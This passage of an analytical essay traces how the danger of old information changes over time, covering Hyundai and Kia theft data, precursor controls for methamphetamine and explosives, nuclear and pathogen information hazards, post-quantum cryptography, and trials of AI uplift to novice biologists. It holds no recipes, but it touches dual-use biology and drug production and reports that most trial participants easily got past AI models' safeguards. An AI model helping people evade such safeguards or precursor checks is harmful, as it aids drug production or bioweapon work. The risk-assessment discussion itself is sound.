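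People had begun to post videos on social media that showed how to steal the cars and challenged others to do the same. The cars themselves had not become any weaker. In the four-factor model, the videos raised *u*, because they taught people who had never stolen a car, and *a*, because they made stealing one a dare. The attention the videos drew was probably as harmful as the instructions, because anyone could have found the weakness since 2011.

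In February 2023 the companies responded with a free software upgrade that lets a car start only with its key in the ignition, along with a window sticker to deter thieves. About two dozen models were eligible, but some versions were excluded because they lacked the alarm system the software needs. The upgrade also works only if the driver locks the car with the key fob, and many drivers habitually use the switch on the door. Fewer cars are therefore protected on a given night than have been upgraded.

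### What the upgrade did

The best evidence comes from the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025). The institute, which is closely linked to IIHS, collects claims data from insurers. Hyundai and Kia gave it the identification numbers of eligible cars and told it which ones had received the upgrade. It used insurance claims from 2023 and 2024 to compare cars with and without the upgrade. A car upgraded during that period counted as upgraded from then on.

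The comparison adjusted for the model and model year, the state, the density of vehicles in the area, the month, the size of the deductible and the driver's age, sex and marital status. The earlier IIHS report used the same approach with data from 2023 alone, and the results changed noticeably with another year of claims:

| Type of claim | Upgraded cars compared with others, 2023 | Upgraded cars compared with others, 2023–24 |
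|---|---|---|
| All theft, including parts and contents | 53% fewer | 46% fewer |
| Theft of the whole car | 64% fewer | 52% fewer |
| Vandalism | 61% more | 50% more |

The rise in vandalism probably comes from failed thefts. A thief who picks an upgraded car by mistake may break a window and damage the steering column before giving up, and the owner then files a vandalism claim. Because the upgrade replaced some thefts with less costly damage, the drop in thefts alone overstates how much harm it prevented.

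The gap between the two groups narrowed because thefts also fell among cars that had not received the upgrade. By December 2024, the theft claim rate for all eligible cars had fallen from its mid-2023 peak by 71% for Hyundai and 68% for Kia. It was still nearly 11 claims a year per 1,000 insured cars for Hyundai and 10 for Kia, compared with an average of under 3 for all manufacturers.

Owners chose whether to get the upgrade, which weakens the comparison. Those who make an appointment at a dealer may also be more careful about where they park, in which case the comparison would overstate the upgrade's benefit. It would understate the benefit if people upgrade because thieves are active on their street, since adjusting for state and vehicle density cannot capture every difference between streets. Consistent with this, the District of Columbia had the highest upgrade rate for both brands and,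 in the study's Hyundai results, the highest theft risk after adjustment.

Most theft claims in the data do not show what the thief took, so the institute identified thefts of whole cars by looking for payments close to the car's value. This method is reasonable but indirect. The data also leave out cars without comprehensive insurance, which covers theft. Owners of old, cheap cars often drop this coverage, so the study probably misses many of the cars that will stay vulnerable longest.

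### Fifteen years or ten months

Scrappage alone would have removed only about 6% of the exposed cars between the mid-2023 peak and December 2024. The observed fall was far larger. Taking the peak as July 2023, 17 months earlier, the half-life for Hyundai is

T = 17 × ln(2) / ln(1/0.29) ≈ 9.5 months

and the same calculation for Kia gives 10.3 months. The half-life of the theft claim rate was therefore about 10 months, against 15 years for the cars.

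A claim rate is the number of claims per insured car, so it does not fall just because there are fewer cars. To estimate the fall in total harm, we also have to count the cars that are scrapped. Adding the two rates of decay (1/10 + 1/180 per month) shortens the half-life only slightly, from 10 months to about 9.5, because few cars are scrapped in that time.

Some of the remaining claims are also unrelated to the missing immobilizers, because thieves steal from every brand of car. The percentage declines imply that claims peaked at about 37 per 1,000 cars for Hyundai and 31 for Kia. If 3 claims per 1,000 is normal, the excess fell from 34 to 8 for Hyundai and from 28 to 7 for Kia, a half-life of a little over 8 months.

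Police reports show a slower decline. According to the National Insurance Crime Bureau, which insurers fund to fight fraud and theft, Hyundai and Kia cars made up 21% of the 1,020,729 US vehicle thefts in 2023, 16% of roughly 850,000 in 2024 and 14% of 659,880 in 2025. Insurance Journal reported the percentages, and the 2023 total comes from News 12's *AAA* (2026).

| Year | Hyundai and Kia thefts | Thefts of other vehicles |
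|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 214,000 | about 806,000 |
| 2024 | about 136,000 | about 714,000 |
| 2025 | about 92,000 | about 567,000 |

Hyundai and Kia thefts fell by 57% in two years, which is a half-life of about 20 months. This is the longest estimate, partly because it starts from the 2023 average, which was below the midyear peak, and includes Hyundais and Kias that always had immobilizers. Thefts of other vehicles also fell by about 30%, for reasons unrelated to this weakness. Estimates of the half-life range from 8 to 20 months depending on the data, but even 20 months is a ninth of the half-life of the cars.

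### Why thefts fell faster than the cars disappeared

The software upgrade explains a modest part of the difference. By December 2024, 41% of the eligible Hyundais in the institute's records had it. If the upgrade cut theft claims on those cars by 46%, it lowered claims on the whole group by about 19% (0.41 × 0.46). For total claims to fall by the observed 71%, other causes that affected cars with and without the upgrade must also have cut claims by about 64%. Hyundai and Kia reported a higher upgrade rate, about 60% by July 2024, possibly because the institute's list includes cars that owners had already scrapped. Even at that rate, the upgrade would directly lower claims by only 28%.

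The rest is mostly a fall in *a*, the number of attempts per car, though the steering-wheel locks that Hyundai, Kia and police forces gave away also contributed. A senior vice president at the Highway Loss Data Institute predicted in August 2024 that claims would drop as thieves learned the cars were harder to steal and "the fad gets stale". The fall among cars without the upgrade fits his prediction, but it could also be a spillover from the upgraded cars, because a thief who can't tell which cars have the software may avoid them all.

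Thieves' confusion about which cars are vulnerable does not always protect owners. In August 2026, police in New Bedford, Massachusetts, were still leaving warning cards on Hyundais and Kias, according to Carscoops' *Police Are Slipping Warning Cards Under Hyundai And Kia Wipers Again* (2026). The cards warn that thieves often find out whether a car is vulnerable only after breaking into it.

Wider changes in crime also contributed. In Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia’s Anti-Theft Measures Fuel Steep Dip in US Vehicle Thefts* (2025), the criminologist Alex Piquero credits police action against theft rings, and the Council on Criminal Justice, a research organization, points to fewer black-market sales. Thefts of all vehicles nationwide fell another 21% in the first half of 2026, according to the National Insurance Crime Bureau's *U.S. Vehicle Thefts Fall 21% in First Half of 2026* (2026). Professional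 theft rings probably explain less of the Hyundai and Kia wave than of car theft in general, since teenagers who steal cars for joyrides don't need a black market to sell them.

The 10-month half-life therefore reflects how thieves behaved more than how secure the cars were. About 3.9 million eligible cars in the institute's records had not received the upgrade by December 2024, though some had already left the road. If a new set of videos became popular, *a* could rise again within weeks, as it did after 2020, and the cars without the upgrade would be about as easy to steal as before. The number of exposed cars is a safer guide for a policy on what to tell strangers than the number of recent thefts.

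### A second fix

State governments did not think the software was enough. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025) describes a settlement with both companies that 36 attorneys general announced in December 2025, and which was then awaiting court approval. The states alleged that thieves could and did bypass the software upgrade, while the companies maintained that it worked against the method in the videos. The institute's figures are compatible with both positions, since a fix can halve thefts and still leave many.

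Hyundai and Kia agreed to offer a free metal reinforcement for the ignition lock, including to owners who had been eligible only for software. They also agreed to fit immobilizers to all future cars they sell in the United States, and to pay up to $4.5 million more to owners whose cars thieves had damaged. Both companies had already made immobilizers standard by 2023, so the promise to fit them mainly prevents the companies from leaving them out again.

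The hardware fix could have a lasting effect in lowering *N*, because it works whether or not the driver uses the key fob and regardless of what is popular on social media. But owners have only one year from the date of their notice to book it. People who bought an old car secondhand may never receive the notice, and a car that has already missed one free fix may well miss another. These cars will probably never be fixed, like the machines that nobody patches. In 2025, the Hyundai Elantra was still the most stolen model in the country, with 21,732 thefts.

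### Who needs old immobilizer information

Many people have good reasons to ask about these weaknesses long after the first headlines. An owner needs to know whether a 2015 car has an immobilizer and whether a free fix is still available, and a buyer should know this before paying for the car. Insurers use the same facts to set premiums, and police use them to decide which owners to warn. A list of affected models and available fixes is enough for all of these people, without instructions for stealing a car. Giving them that list helps reduce the number of vulnerable cars.

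Lawyers and engineers need more detail. *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup* (Leong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit in which about 200 insurers seek more than $1 billion from Hyundai and Kia. Experts in such a case may have to explain exactly why cars from 2011 were easy to steal. Researchers and students use old failures like Megamos Crypto to learn how to design better systems.

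Requests from locksmiths and repairers are the most difficult, because a thief may ask the same question word for word. A customer who has lost every key to a 12-year-old car needs someone who can make the immobilizer accept a new one, and a company was openly selling software for such repairs when Volkswagen went to court. Such honest requests probably become more common as cars age and dealers stop supporting them, even though the remaining cars are no better protected.

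## Do controls on chemicals make old recipes harmless?

Instructions for making a drug or an explosive are of little use to someone who can't get the ingredients. Governments therefore restrict precursors, the chemicals that producers need and that usually have legitimate uses too. These restrictions lower *u*, because a person who has the recipe is still likely to fail, but *u* can rise again as soon as someone finds another source. Unlike a patch, which makes machines safe, restrictions don't reduce *N*, the number of exposed targets, because people remain just as vulnerable to an explosion.

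### Ways to restrict a chemical

The strictest control is a ban on selling a chemical to the public. A licensing system lets people buy it if an authority has approved them, and a sales limit lets everyone buy a small amount. Manufacturers can also reformulate a product without the chemical or stop selling the product.

The EU uses bans and licenses to control chemicals that can be made into explosives. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists attacks with such explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon between 2015 and 2019. The EU's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, restricts which of these chemicals the public may buy, possess and use, and requires businesses to report suspicious transactions.

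Each country chooses between a ban and licensing. In the Commission's November 2025 list, which covers the 27 EU countries and Norway, 17 countries have a ban, eight license at least one substance, and the position of the other three is unclear. The Commission was still evaluating the regulation then. It plans to revise the regulation to fix any shortcomings it finds, according to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff*, a Norwegian page that follows EU legislation.

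The best-known American controls apply to cold medicines that contain pseudoephedrine or related ingredients, which people can turn into methamphetamine. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales. A federal law, the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, followed in March 2006 and is still in force. *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006), the Drug Enforcement Administration rule that put the law into effect, limits how much a customer can buy in a day and in 30 days. Shops must also keep the products out of customers' reach, check identification and record most sales in a logbook.

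### The 1995 shortage

The best-measured case predates both laws. In mid-1995, the US government acted against companies supplying precursors to methamphetamine producers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, treated the sudden shortage as a natural experiment. They compared prices, purity, hospital admissions and arrests in California before and after the action, and also checked whether the figures for other drugs had changed.

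| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |

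Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, so a general shift in drug use or hospital practice is an unlikely explanation. However, Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The action halved one kind of harm almost at once, but within 18 months the harm had returned to roughly its earlier level. If the effect faded steadily over that period, admissions averaged 25% below normal, and the action prevented as many admissions as a complete halt of four and a half months would have.

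In *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, a commentary on an earlier study of American precursor laws, Reuter and Caulkins (2003) argued that the benefit depends more on the total reduction over time than on the initial fall in admissions, which the study had measured. They also pointed out that national figures gave mixed support to the 1995 result. Emergency-department reports involving methamphetamine fell 31% while those for other drugs rose 6%, but national prices did not rise. The lack of a price rise may not contradict Dobkin and Nicosia, because a price spike of less than four months is hard to see in quarterly national figures.

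### Which controls last

The 1995 action was unusually successful. In *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 precursor controls and enforcement actions and judged 14 of the 37 effective.

| Target | Number | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| Closure of a company diverting chemicals | 2 | 2 |

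Even these figures overstate how well retail controls work, because the review counts a law as effective if it reduced the number of illegal labs, even if the drug became no harder to buy. The controls that failed mostly targeted chemicals that producers weren't using, affected only small producers, or left producers with another source.

How long the effect lasts depends on how many alternatives producers have. The review found that the effect on methamphetamine typically lasts between four months and two years, and it attributes the quick recovery to producers' ability to change methods, ingredients and locations. Cocaine production is less flexible. In 2006, the United States restricted a chemical used to make cocaine. Cocaine prices then doubled, and the number of Americans who had used the drug in the past year fell by 32%. Studies that followed the market for five to eight years found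 little or no recovery.

The review also credits a 1989 law with nearly doubling the price of heroin and raising the price of cocaine by 36%, but that evidence is weaker. Reuter and Caulkins noted that the Colombian and American governments began a major crackdown on cocaine that same year, and that emergency-department reports for several drugs fell together. The 2006 result is more convincing because heroin and marijuana use did not change. Separating a law's effect from other events at the time is generally difficult, and Giommoni and colleagues rated 7 of the 26 studies at high risk of this problem.

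### A recipe that came back

A recipe that falls out of use after its ingredients are controlled can come back. Methamphetamine producers have relied on two main methods. The United States tightly controlled the key precursor for the older one in 1980, and over the following years most producers switched to a method based on ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. Mexico, the source of much of the American supply, then restricted pseudoephedrine in 2005 and banned it in 2008. Large producers there returned to the older method, and within a few years most of the samples that DEA chemists analyzed had been made that way.

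Seizure data show part of the change. Methamphetamine exists in two mirror-image forms, one much more potent than the other. The newer method produced the potent form, while the older one originally produced a mixture of both. After Mexico's first controls in 2005, American seizures of the potent form fell by 62%, according to Giommoni and colleagues, and they fell further after a second set of controls that November. Some of this decline was probably due to a shortage and some to a change of method, but the figures don't show how much was due to each.

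Producers improved the older method, so their return to it after the controls did not leave a weaker drug on the market. The DEA's *2019 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2019) reports that the price of a pure gram of methamphetamine fell from $68 to $56 between 2013 and 2017, and that average purity reached 97.5% in late 2018. Caulkins (2025), in *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission Public Hearing on Methamphetamine*, writes that almost all methamphetamine sold in the United States is now highly pure and that the weaker mixture is "largely a thing of the past". A pure gram had cost more than $200 in 1989, though the price series are not strictly comparable and larger-scale production explains some of the fall.

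An example with invented numbers shows why a recipe can fall out of use and later return. Suppose method A costs $100 a batch and method B costs $150, so producers use A. A control on A's precursor raises the cost of A to $300, and everyone moves to B. Years later, a control on B's precursor raises the cost of B to $400. Producers go back to A, although it is no cheaper or easier than when they abandoned it.

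Knowing how to carry out method A was worth nothing to a producer while B cost $150, but it saved $100 a batch once B cost $400. Its value depended on the price of B, which someone studying only method A would not have checked. Low use of a recipe is therefore poor evidence that it has become safe to share, much as a year without attacks is poor evidence that a software flaw has become harmless. A better test is whether producers would turn to the recipe if the method they now prefer became expensive.

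The example also shows that the controls had some effect, since producers ended up with their original method at three times the original cost. That cost could fall if they find cheaper ways to work, as the methamphetamine producers did.

Fentanyl may be the next test of these controls. The average purity of the fentanyl powder that the DEA seized fell from 19.2% in its 2024 report to 11.36% in its 2025 report (Filter, *DEA Annual Report*, 2025). *Synthetic Drugs in Latin America* (Galdamez, 2025) reports that, according to the agency, Mexican producers are having more trouble obtaining precursors. The drop in purity is consistent with a working control, but methamphetamine also lost most of its purity in 1995 and regained it within 18 months.

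### Leftover stocks

A new control rarely removes chemicals that people already have. Legitimate businesses also need time to adjust, and anyone else can use that time to stock up. The EU adopted its explosives regulation 19 months before it applied. Its controls on nine more drug precursors (European Union Drugs Agency [EUDA], 2026) took effect on September 18, 2026, after a four-month transition period.

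Existing stocks of a chemical affect how the danger declines after a ban. A ban has no effect on a producer with two years' supply until that supply runs out, and then it takes full effect. With many holders and stocks of different sizes, the danger falls gradually, and a few large stocks can prolong it for a long time. A half-life measured from the date of the ban would be misleading in either case. The EU regulation restricts possession as well as sales, which at least makes it illegal for the public to keep old stocks without permission, although the authorities still have to find them.

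### Differences between countries

A recipe can be nearly useless in one country and practical in another. The Czech Republic tightened its rules on methamphetamine precursors in 2009, but arrests and hospital admissions for poisoning did not fall. In *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (2020), Petruželka and Barták studied the change. Giommoni and colleagues report that Petruželka and Barták attributed the result to more organized groups, which took over and brought in chemicals from neighboring countries with looser rules.

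The finished drug can cross a border too. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) compared American states that restricted cold medicines at different times, before and after their laws took effect. They estimated that the restrictions cut the number of methamphetamine labs by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. Yet they found no rise in price after adjusting for quality, and no change in positive drug tests at work or in hospitals, apparently because people bought methamphetamine made elsewhere.

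A later study by Freylejer and Orr (2023), which Giommoni and colleagues summarize, did find an effect on price. It estimated that the controls raised the cost of domestic production by 114% to 190%. Prices rose by 30% to 35% near the Mexican border and by 40% to 55% in the areas farthest from it, where imports were less dominant. Without the switch to Mexican supply, the price increase would have been several times as large. Giommoni and colleagues call the actual price increases minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a rise of up to 55%.

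The two studies differ on price, but in both, imports undid much of the controls' effect. Rules shared across countries would leave fewer gaps. The EU has two regulations on drug precursors, one for trade within the EU and one for trade with other countries. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (2026) describes a Commission proposal to replace both with a single regulation. According to the European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*, the proposal is meant to make precursors less available to drug producers while simplifying legitimate trade.

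An AI model answers people in many countries and usually can't verify where they are. If a developer relaxed its rules on a recipe because one government had banned the precursor, it would also relax them for people who could still buy it.

### What controls still achieve

Having fewer methamphetamine labs is a benefit even if drug use stays the same, because the labs produce toxic waste and can injure people nearby. Mississippi made the cold medicines used to make methamphetamine prescription-only in 2010, and estimates of the resulting fall in small labs range from 50% to 77%. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no effect of the law on methamphetamine prices and concluded that it was unlikely to change drug use much.

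That result is discouraging for drug policy but less so for explosives. A drug network can move production abroad and import the product. Someone planning an attack alone has no such network and is more like the small producers whom retail controls did stop. The comparison is only suggestive, since an attacker may need to succeed just once, while a drug lab has to keep buying ingredients. Attacks with homemade explosives are also too rare for the before-and-after studies possible with drugs, so nobody can estimate the effect of the EU regulation in the same way.

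Controls also make suspicious buyers easier to detect. A buyer who must show identification, apply for a license or deal with a seller trained to report suspicious orders may leave a trail or give up. This protection can work even if the recipe is easy to find online. A model could therefore do more harm by explaining how to avoid the checks than by repeating an old recipe, because that advice would make every recipe that needs the chemical more useful.

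Policymakers have to weigh the benefits of a control against the burden on everyone else, including patients who want a cold remedy and companies that must keep records. Reuter and Caulkins warned that this burden may stay the same while drug producers adapt, so a control that is worthwhile in its first year may no longer be worthwhile ten years later. But repealing it would make the old method easier again, and producers who had forgotten it could look it up.

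## Which information stays dangerous or grows more so?

Patches, recalls and chemical controls can make information less dangerous without changing the information itself. For some information, such as the design of a nuclear weapon, no such measure removes the danger permanently. Other information has become more dangerous because a defense has lapsed or the tools for using it have become cheaper. A flaw in encryption can also expose messages that people sent years before anyone found the flaw.

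### Nuclear weapon designs

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that even with perfect knowledge, only large, state-like actors could build such a weapon. By contrast, a single person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software.

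Controls on nuclear materials lower *u*, as precursor controls do, and they work better because a bomb maker has almost no substitutes. But a bomb design remains useful to anyone who obtains the material. Suppose a group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of obtaining it, and that a good design would then raise the group's chance of building a working bomb from 10% to 60%. The uplift from the design is 1 in 200,000. If security at a storage site deteriorates and the chance of obtaining the material rises to 1 in 1,000, the uplift becomes 1 in 2,000, which makes the same design a hundred times as dangerous.

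The fissile material for nuclear weapons also lasts a long time. Leftover stocks of a chemical run out as people use them, but plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years and uranium-235 one of about 700 million. It therefore makes sense to treat detailed weapon designs as a lasting hazard, as American law does by exempting them from automatic declassification. But an AI model adds almost no danger by explaining the general physics of fission, which students have learned from textbooks for generations.

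### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about 30% of the people it infected and, as Lewis and colleagues note, more people in the 20th century than all wars combined. Vaccination ended the disease, and after the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, the countries that still vaccinated the general public soon stopped. The world's population has since grown from about 4.4 billion to more than 8 billion, and most people alive now were born after routine vaccination ended. *Re-creation of Horsepox Virus* (Imperiale, 2018) described the risk of someone releasing smallpox on a "largely unvaccinated human population".

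The vaccine still exists, but hardly any children receive it, so *N* has grown for more than four decades. Governments could reduce *N* again with stored vaccine, probably much faster than it rose, but they would have little reason to vaccinate everyone until an outbreak had begun.

Meanwhile, as Bostrom feared, machines that make DNA have improved. The growth rates of the two trends add together. To use invented numbers, if the number of people without immunity doubles every 40 years and the uplift from the genome doubles every 5, the danger grows by 1/40 + 1/5, or 9/40, doublings a year. It therefore doubles about every four and a half years, and most of that growth comes from the better, cheaper machines.

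### The horsepox paper

In January 2018, researchers at the University of Alberta described in the journal *PLOS ONE* how they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. According to *Horsepox* (Coyne, 2018), nobody had detected horsepox in the wild since the mid-1980s. The team worked from the genetic sequence of a virus found in a Mongolian horse in 1976. Tonix, an American company that hoped to sell a new smallpox vaccine, paid for the work.

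Two of the researchers, Noyce and Evans (2018), accepted in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that any method that can assemble horsepox could also assemble the smallpox virus. They argued that this made their work especially relevant to the agencies guarding against smallpox, because locking up the last known stocks in Russia and the United States was no longer enough.

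*Horsepox and the need for a new norm* starts from the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion, that publishing the full details in one paper was ill-advised. It quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advises the World Health Organization on smallpox research, as saying that paper contained things he "wouldn't know how to do". Some virologists did not consider it a major technical advance. Thiel (2018), that paper's academic editor, called the concern valid in *Synthetic viruses* but thought publication had not much changed the likelihood of smallpox returning.

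The benefits were also disputed. Koblentz (2018) argued in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* that the case for a horsepox vaccine had a weak scientific foundation and an even weaker commercial one. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) treated the controversy as an example of how hard it is to forecast a discovery's risks or benefits.

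Much of this disagreement is about how large *u* was in 2018, which nobody measured. Thiel could have been right about 2018 and still be wrong about 2028, because the paper will remain available as the equipment gets cheaper. But if another laboratory would have published a similar method a few years later, withholding this one would have delayed access only until then. The English court faced the same limit with Megamos Crypto, although the delay could be more useful here if governments used it to prepare.

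### The 1918 influenza virus

Bostrom mentioned the genomes of smallpox and 1918 influenza together, but more people are now vulnerable to smallpox and fewer to the 1918 virus. The 1918 pandemic killed at least 50 million people, with a fatality rate of about 2.5%. Descendants of the virus then circulated as seasonal influenza for much of the century, and a related strain spread worldwide in 2009. Infections and yearly vaccines have left many people with some immunity, so the original virus would probably spread less easily now. Doctors can also use antibiotics to treat the bacterial pneumonia that killed many of the victims, which lowers *L*.

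How much protection people have is uncertain, since exposing them to the virus to test it would be unethical. Cheaper DNA synthesis raises *u* for this genome, as it does for smallpox. The total danger may have risen or fallen since scientists published the sequence, but it has almost certainly grown less than the danger from smallpox, so a single rule for "old virus genomes" would be too crude.

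### Deciding about a hazard that can grow

Lewis and colleagues recommend that researchers consider the "forecast hazard" of their work, meaning the danger it is likely to pose later, as well as its danger today. They advise doing this before starting an experiment, because late attempts to keep a result secret tend to draw attention to it. They then recommend estimating how much the information would help people with good and bad intentions, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages those with bad intentions.

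An old and apparently harmless fact can become dangerous because of a discovery elsewhere, since dangerous projects often need several pieces of information. Lewis and colleagues compare such projects to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. Suppose a project needs three pieces, and a person working alone has a 50% chance of finding each of two easy ones and a 1% chance of finding the hard one. The chance of finding all three is 0.25%, and publishing one easy piece raises it to 0.5%. But if someone has already published the hard piece, the chance starts at 25%, and publishing the same easy piece raises it to 50%, an increase a hundred times as large.

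The danger also depends on who might use the information. Sharing an easily discovered fact does little harm if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, since they probably know it already. It may do more harm if they are numerous and unskilled, because many of them might never discover it on their own.

Three biological cases show how hard these judgments are. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Some people feared that a similar change could help smallpox overcome its vaccine. Lewis and colleagues think the possible harm was so great that publication needed an unusually strong justification. Yet some experts thought the mousepox paper had helped, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and encouraged work on drugs against smallpox.

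A dispute over H5N1 bird flu in 2011 was different because the threat could come from nature as well as from people. Two laboratories had found that the virus could become contagious between mammals. Publishing the details might help someone who wanted to cause a pandemic, but withholding them could make it harder for health officials to notice the same mutations in wild birds.

In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize. A journal let them withhold the genetic sequence because no antitoxin was available, a reason that would no longer apply once an effective one existed. But while the sequence was withheld, fewer laboratories could study the toxin. When other researchers later obtained the strain, their tests contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

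Lewis and colleagues generally treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating the hazard could be far worse than overestimating it. But in the toxin case, caution delayed the tests that would have reduced the uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues also suggest intermediate options, such as checking who gets access, which would have suited that case better than withholding the sequence from nearly everyone.

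### Messages recorded before the encryption failed

Encryption makes a message unreadable without the right key, but an eavesdropper can still copy the encrypted text and store it. If the encryption fails ten years later, the eavesdropper can read the copy, and the sender has no way to secure it. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a US National Security Agency (NSA) warning issued on December 2, 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

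The timing follows a simple rule, usually credited to the cryptographer Michele Mosca. Suppose an organization needs its messages to stay secret for *x* years and will take *y* years to switch to stronger encryption. The last weakly protected message goes out in year *y* and must stay secret until year *x + y*. If attackers learn to break the old encryption after *z* years, all the messages stay secret for long enough only if

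x + y ≤ z

A hospital that must keep data secret for 20 years and takes three years to switch to new encryption needs the old encryption to hold for 23 years. Switching in two years would only reduce that to 22.

Patching a computer reduces the number of exposed targets, *N*. Switching to new encryption only stops *N* from growing, because messages that were already recorded stay exposed. The danger then fades only as fast as their contents stop mattering. A merger plan loses most of its value on the day the companies announce it, but a medical record or an informant's name can remain sensitive for a lifetime.

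### The cryptography statement of December 2026

This problem became more urgent on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the US government before publishing, and they say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. In a December 2 statement, the NSA and two other government offices likewise found no "immediate and widespread threat".

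The companies withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and said they were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both had originally planned to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards, but now plan to finish by the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

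Others have more time. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a 2026 executive order moved the US federal deadline for the switch from 2035 to 2030, and that Google is aiming for 2029. An organization that finishes in mid-2027 rather than 2030 denies eavesdroppers about three years of weakly protected messages, but finishing early doesn't protect the messages they already have.

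Because the companies withheld the names of the algorithms, outsiders cannot tell how many recorded messages are at risk. After being briefed, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that the findings affect RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two widely used families of methods. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too recommended switching quickly. If the weaknesses affect only digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, an attacker could forge new messages but not read old ones.

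In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) objects to the secrecy. He writes that people without solid information are panicking, and that carrying out a major upgrade in a panic is expensive. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly. The secrecy may not last anyway. Two teams made such discoveries within months of each other, so a third could too, although both teams are American companies with similar models, which makes them weaker evidence of this than two unrelated groups would be.

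Keeping methods for breaking encryption secret is meant to give defenders time to switch to stronger encryption. But even if every organization had switched, publishing the methods could still help eavesdroppers read what they recorded earlier. The usual practice of publishing a software flaw once most people have the patch therefore does not carry over neatly.

The replacement standards may also become less secure over time. Days before the joint statement, Anthropic released research describing a method that weakens the mathematics behind two of them. The method poses no practical threat, but Otto reports that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. The joint statement describes these results as unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses, but they support the advice Otto heard from industry to build systems whose cryptography is easy to replace.

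### AI and the skill to use old information

Much old information has stayed fairly safe because few people have the skill to use it. If AI models supply some of that skill, they raise *u* for many old documents at once. The likely users would also shift from a few experts toward many amateurs, and Lewis and colleagues thought that publicizing even easy facts to amateurs could be risky.

Two trials published in February 2026 measured this effect in biology, with very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered, the novices with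 AI did better than the experts. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

The trial had only 57 participants, and a few of them found some of the questions posted online. The comparison with experts also favors the novices, because the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

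*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical skill instead. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that modeled steps in making a virus.

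| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core series of tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

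These results are only partly reassuring. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the main result allows a completion rate with AI of up to 2.62 times the rate without it, or about 17%. Forecasters had also expected a large effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and skilled forecasters before the results came out, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 27% with AI and 12% without.

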